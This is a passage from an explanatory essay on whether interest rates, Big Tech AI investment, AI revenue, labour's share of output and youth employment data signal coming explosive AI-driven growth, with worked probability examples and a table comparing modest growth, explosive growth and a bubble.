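A 50% chance of explosive growth would raise interest rates by much less than half the amount that certainty would. People save mainly for the futures in which they will need the money, so someone who might be very rich in 2056 but might also be an ordinary pensioner will still save for retirement. An interest rate of 20% would therefore be excellent evidence that investors expected explosive growth, but a rate of 3.5% would not show that they had dismissed it.

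The ten-year rate in this example stays at 3% even if investors are certain of the explosion, because it begins only after ten years. Stanford's tracker uses only the ten-year rate, so it might pick up an explosion that investors expected in the early 2030s but would probably miss one they expected in the 2040s.

Rates also reflect only what investors believe, and investors may be wrong. Professional forecasters missed the last two turns in US productivity growth, and bond investors may be no better at predicting a change that has never happened before. But investors lose money when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful. Halperin told the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin, in *Basil Halperin*, that this is why he prefers market prices to forecasting websites, where people do not stake money on their answers. He knew of no good long-range betting market on advanced AI.

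A small group of investors who expected explosive growth might also be unable to move the price of government bonds, because that market is so large. They could bet that rates would rise, but they would make little profit until others came to agree with them, and they might run out of money first. If the explosion came before anyone else agreed, they would be rich anyway and have less use for their winnings. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center).

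Even investors who all expected explosive growth might not want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves list several exceptions. If AI brings new products such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life, money may stay as valuable to people as before, even as they get richer. People who mostly care about being richer than their neighbours gain little when everyone gets richer. And if AI might make some people poor, they have a reason to save more.

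Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term rates tended to fall rather than rise. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and rates stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

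Under the standard theory, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also give explanations compatible with faster growth. For example, AI's profits may go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or faster growth may make the government's debt look safer. Their data cannot settle which explanation is right, but they suggest that investors take AI seriously and make it hard to infer the opposite from low rates.

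Many other things move interest rates, including government borrowing, inflation worries and central bank decisions. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, even if they turned out to be a mistake. The tracker's latest mild rating for real rates is therefore very weak evidence of an approaching explosion, especially since the lab still describes rates as not decisively outside their historical range.

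How much the lack of a large rise in interest rates should count against explosive growth depends mostly on how much someone trusts investors to see it coming. A forecaster might start with a 30% probability of explosive growth and think that rates had a 95% chance of staying near their usual range if it wasn't coming. If they think that chance was 30% if explosive growth was coming, their forecast should fall to 12%. If they think it was 80%, their forecast should fall only to 27%. The 80% estimate is easier to defend for explosive growth in the 2040s, because a moderate probability of it would raise rates only a little.

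Chow and colleagues do not recommend using share prices instead. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices further. A rising stock market could therefore be consistent with almost any view of AI's long-run effects.

### Investment, revenue and labour's share

Spending on AI has already risen a lot. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts their plans for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, or 80% more than in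 2025, though not all of the spending is for AI.

This spending could lead to modest growth, with AI earning back its cost and adding a percentage point or two to the growth rate. It could also lead to explosive growth, or turn out to be a bubble, in which customers never pay enough to justify the investment. The next table shows how three signals should develop in each case.

| Signal | Modest growth | Explosive growth | Bubble |
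|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | High, then levels off | Keeps growing fast, increasingly out of revenue | High, then collapses |
| What customers pay for AI | Enough to repay the investment | Many times that, as AI takes over paid work | Too little to repay the investment |
| Labour's share of output | Continues its slow fall | Falls by several points a year | No lasting change |

The high level of investment in 2026 is a poor guide to whether modest growth, explosive growth or a bubble is coming, because it fits all three. Suppose a forecaster gives modest growth a 50% chance, explosive growth 20% and a bubble 30%, and thinks investment this high had a 60% chance of occurring under modest growth, 90% under explosive growth and 95% in a bubble. Seeing the investment should raise the forecaster's probability of explosive growth from 20% to 24% and of a bubble from 30% to 37%.

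Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter, who infer high expectations of growth from the size of these investments, though with great uncertainty. That is a reasonable inference about what executives hope for, but a company might also invest heavily because it fears losing customers to a rival with better AI. Four companies could each have good reason to do so even if their combined spending was too high.

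How fast AI investment grows over the next few years should be more informative than its level. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI investment grows from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. That is about 16% a year, much slower than in 2026. If an explosion were underway by 2031, with output growing by 30% a year and part of it used to build ever more AI workers, investment would have to grow much faster than the model forecasts.

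Revenue is a better signal than investment if it comes from people who use AI rather than from companies that are building it. Wang and Chen report that the chip maker Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centres in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. That shows real demand for chips, but most of Nvidia's revenue is other companies' investment, so a forecaster who counts both as signs of a boom is counting much of the same money twice. Nvidia's sales would be just as high in a bubble. AI developers' revenue can be misleading in a similar way when their customers are start-ups that pay them with investors' money.

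By a rough calculation, if companies invested $740 billion every year, the equipment lasted five years and investors wanted a 10% return, final customers would have to pay nearly $1 trillion a year for AI, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. Revenue that stayed far below this for several years would suggest a bubble. Revenue of about $1 trillion would justify the investment without explosive growth, since it is only about 3% of US output and much of it would come from abroad. For AI to replace most of the world's office workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, customers would probably have to spend many times more.

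Rapid growth in AI revenue is hard to interpret until revenue gets near those levels, because doubling every year from a small base fits all three outcomes. Explosive growth becomes the better explanation if revenue keeps doubling after it passes a trillion dollars, particularly if customers pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They point to the late 1990s, when many internet companies were hugely overvalued even though the internet later became central to the economy. A crash in AI investment in 2028 would therefore be strong evidence against explosive growth by 2030, because the necessary investment would have stopped, but much weaker evidence against explosive growth in the 2040s.

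Labour's share of US business output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest on record. This is consistent with theories of explosive growth, which predict that if machines replaced workers, most income would go to the machines' owners. But the share has been drifting down for a quarter of a century, so it will often set new lows. The record also adds little to the evidence from the high capital share on Stanford's tracker, since income that does not go to labour goes to capital.

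The speed at which labour's share falls matters more than the record low. If labour receives 53%, capital receives 47%, which is 33 points below the level at which growth passes 20% in Nordhaus's simulation. At the pace he found after 2000, capital's share would take 70 years to reach that level. To reach it by 2036, the share would have to rise by 3.3 points a year, seven times as fast. Two or three years of such increases would be very hard to explain without large-scale automation, and they could happen while productivity growth was still unclear. A fall in labour's share of a few tenths of a point a year is easy to explain in other ways. Nordhaus notes that some economists attribute much of the earlier change to housing or measurement errors.

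AI might reduce employment in particular occupations before labour's total share changes much. The Stanford lab tracks this with payroll records from 25,000 US companies. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment across all ages has grown in both groups, by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

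The lab also cites research that makes AI a less certain cause. One study found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. Another found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was no stronger at companies that encouraged their staff to use AI. Even if AI is responsible, hiring of junior programmers and customer-service agents could fall without the economy ever growing faster than 3%. If AI were on its way to replacing labour in general, the decline should spread to experienced workers and then to other occupations. So far, the lab sees only faint signs of this spread among workers up to age 34, and none among older workers.
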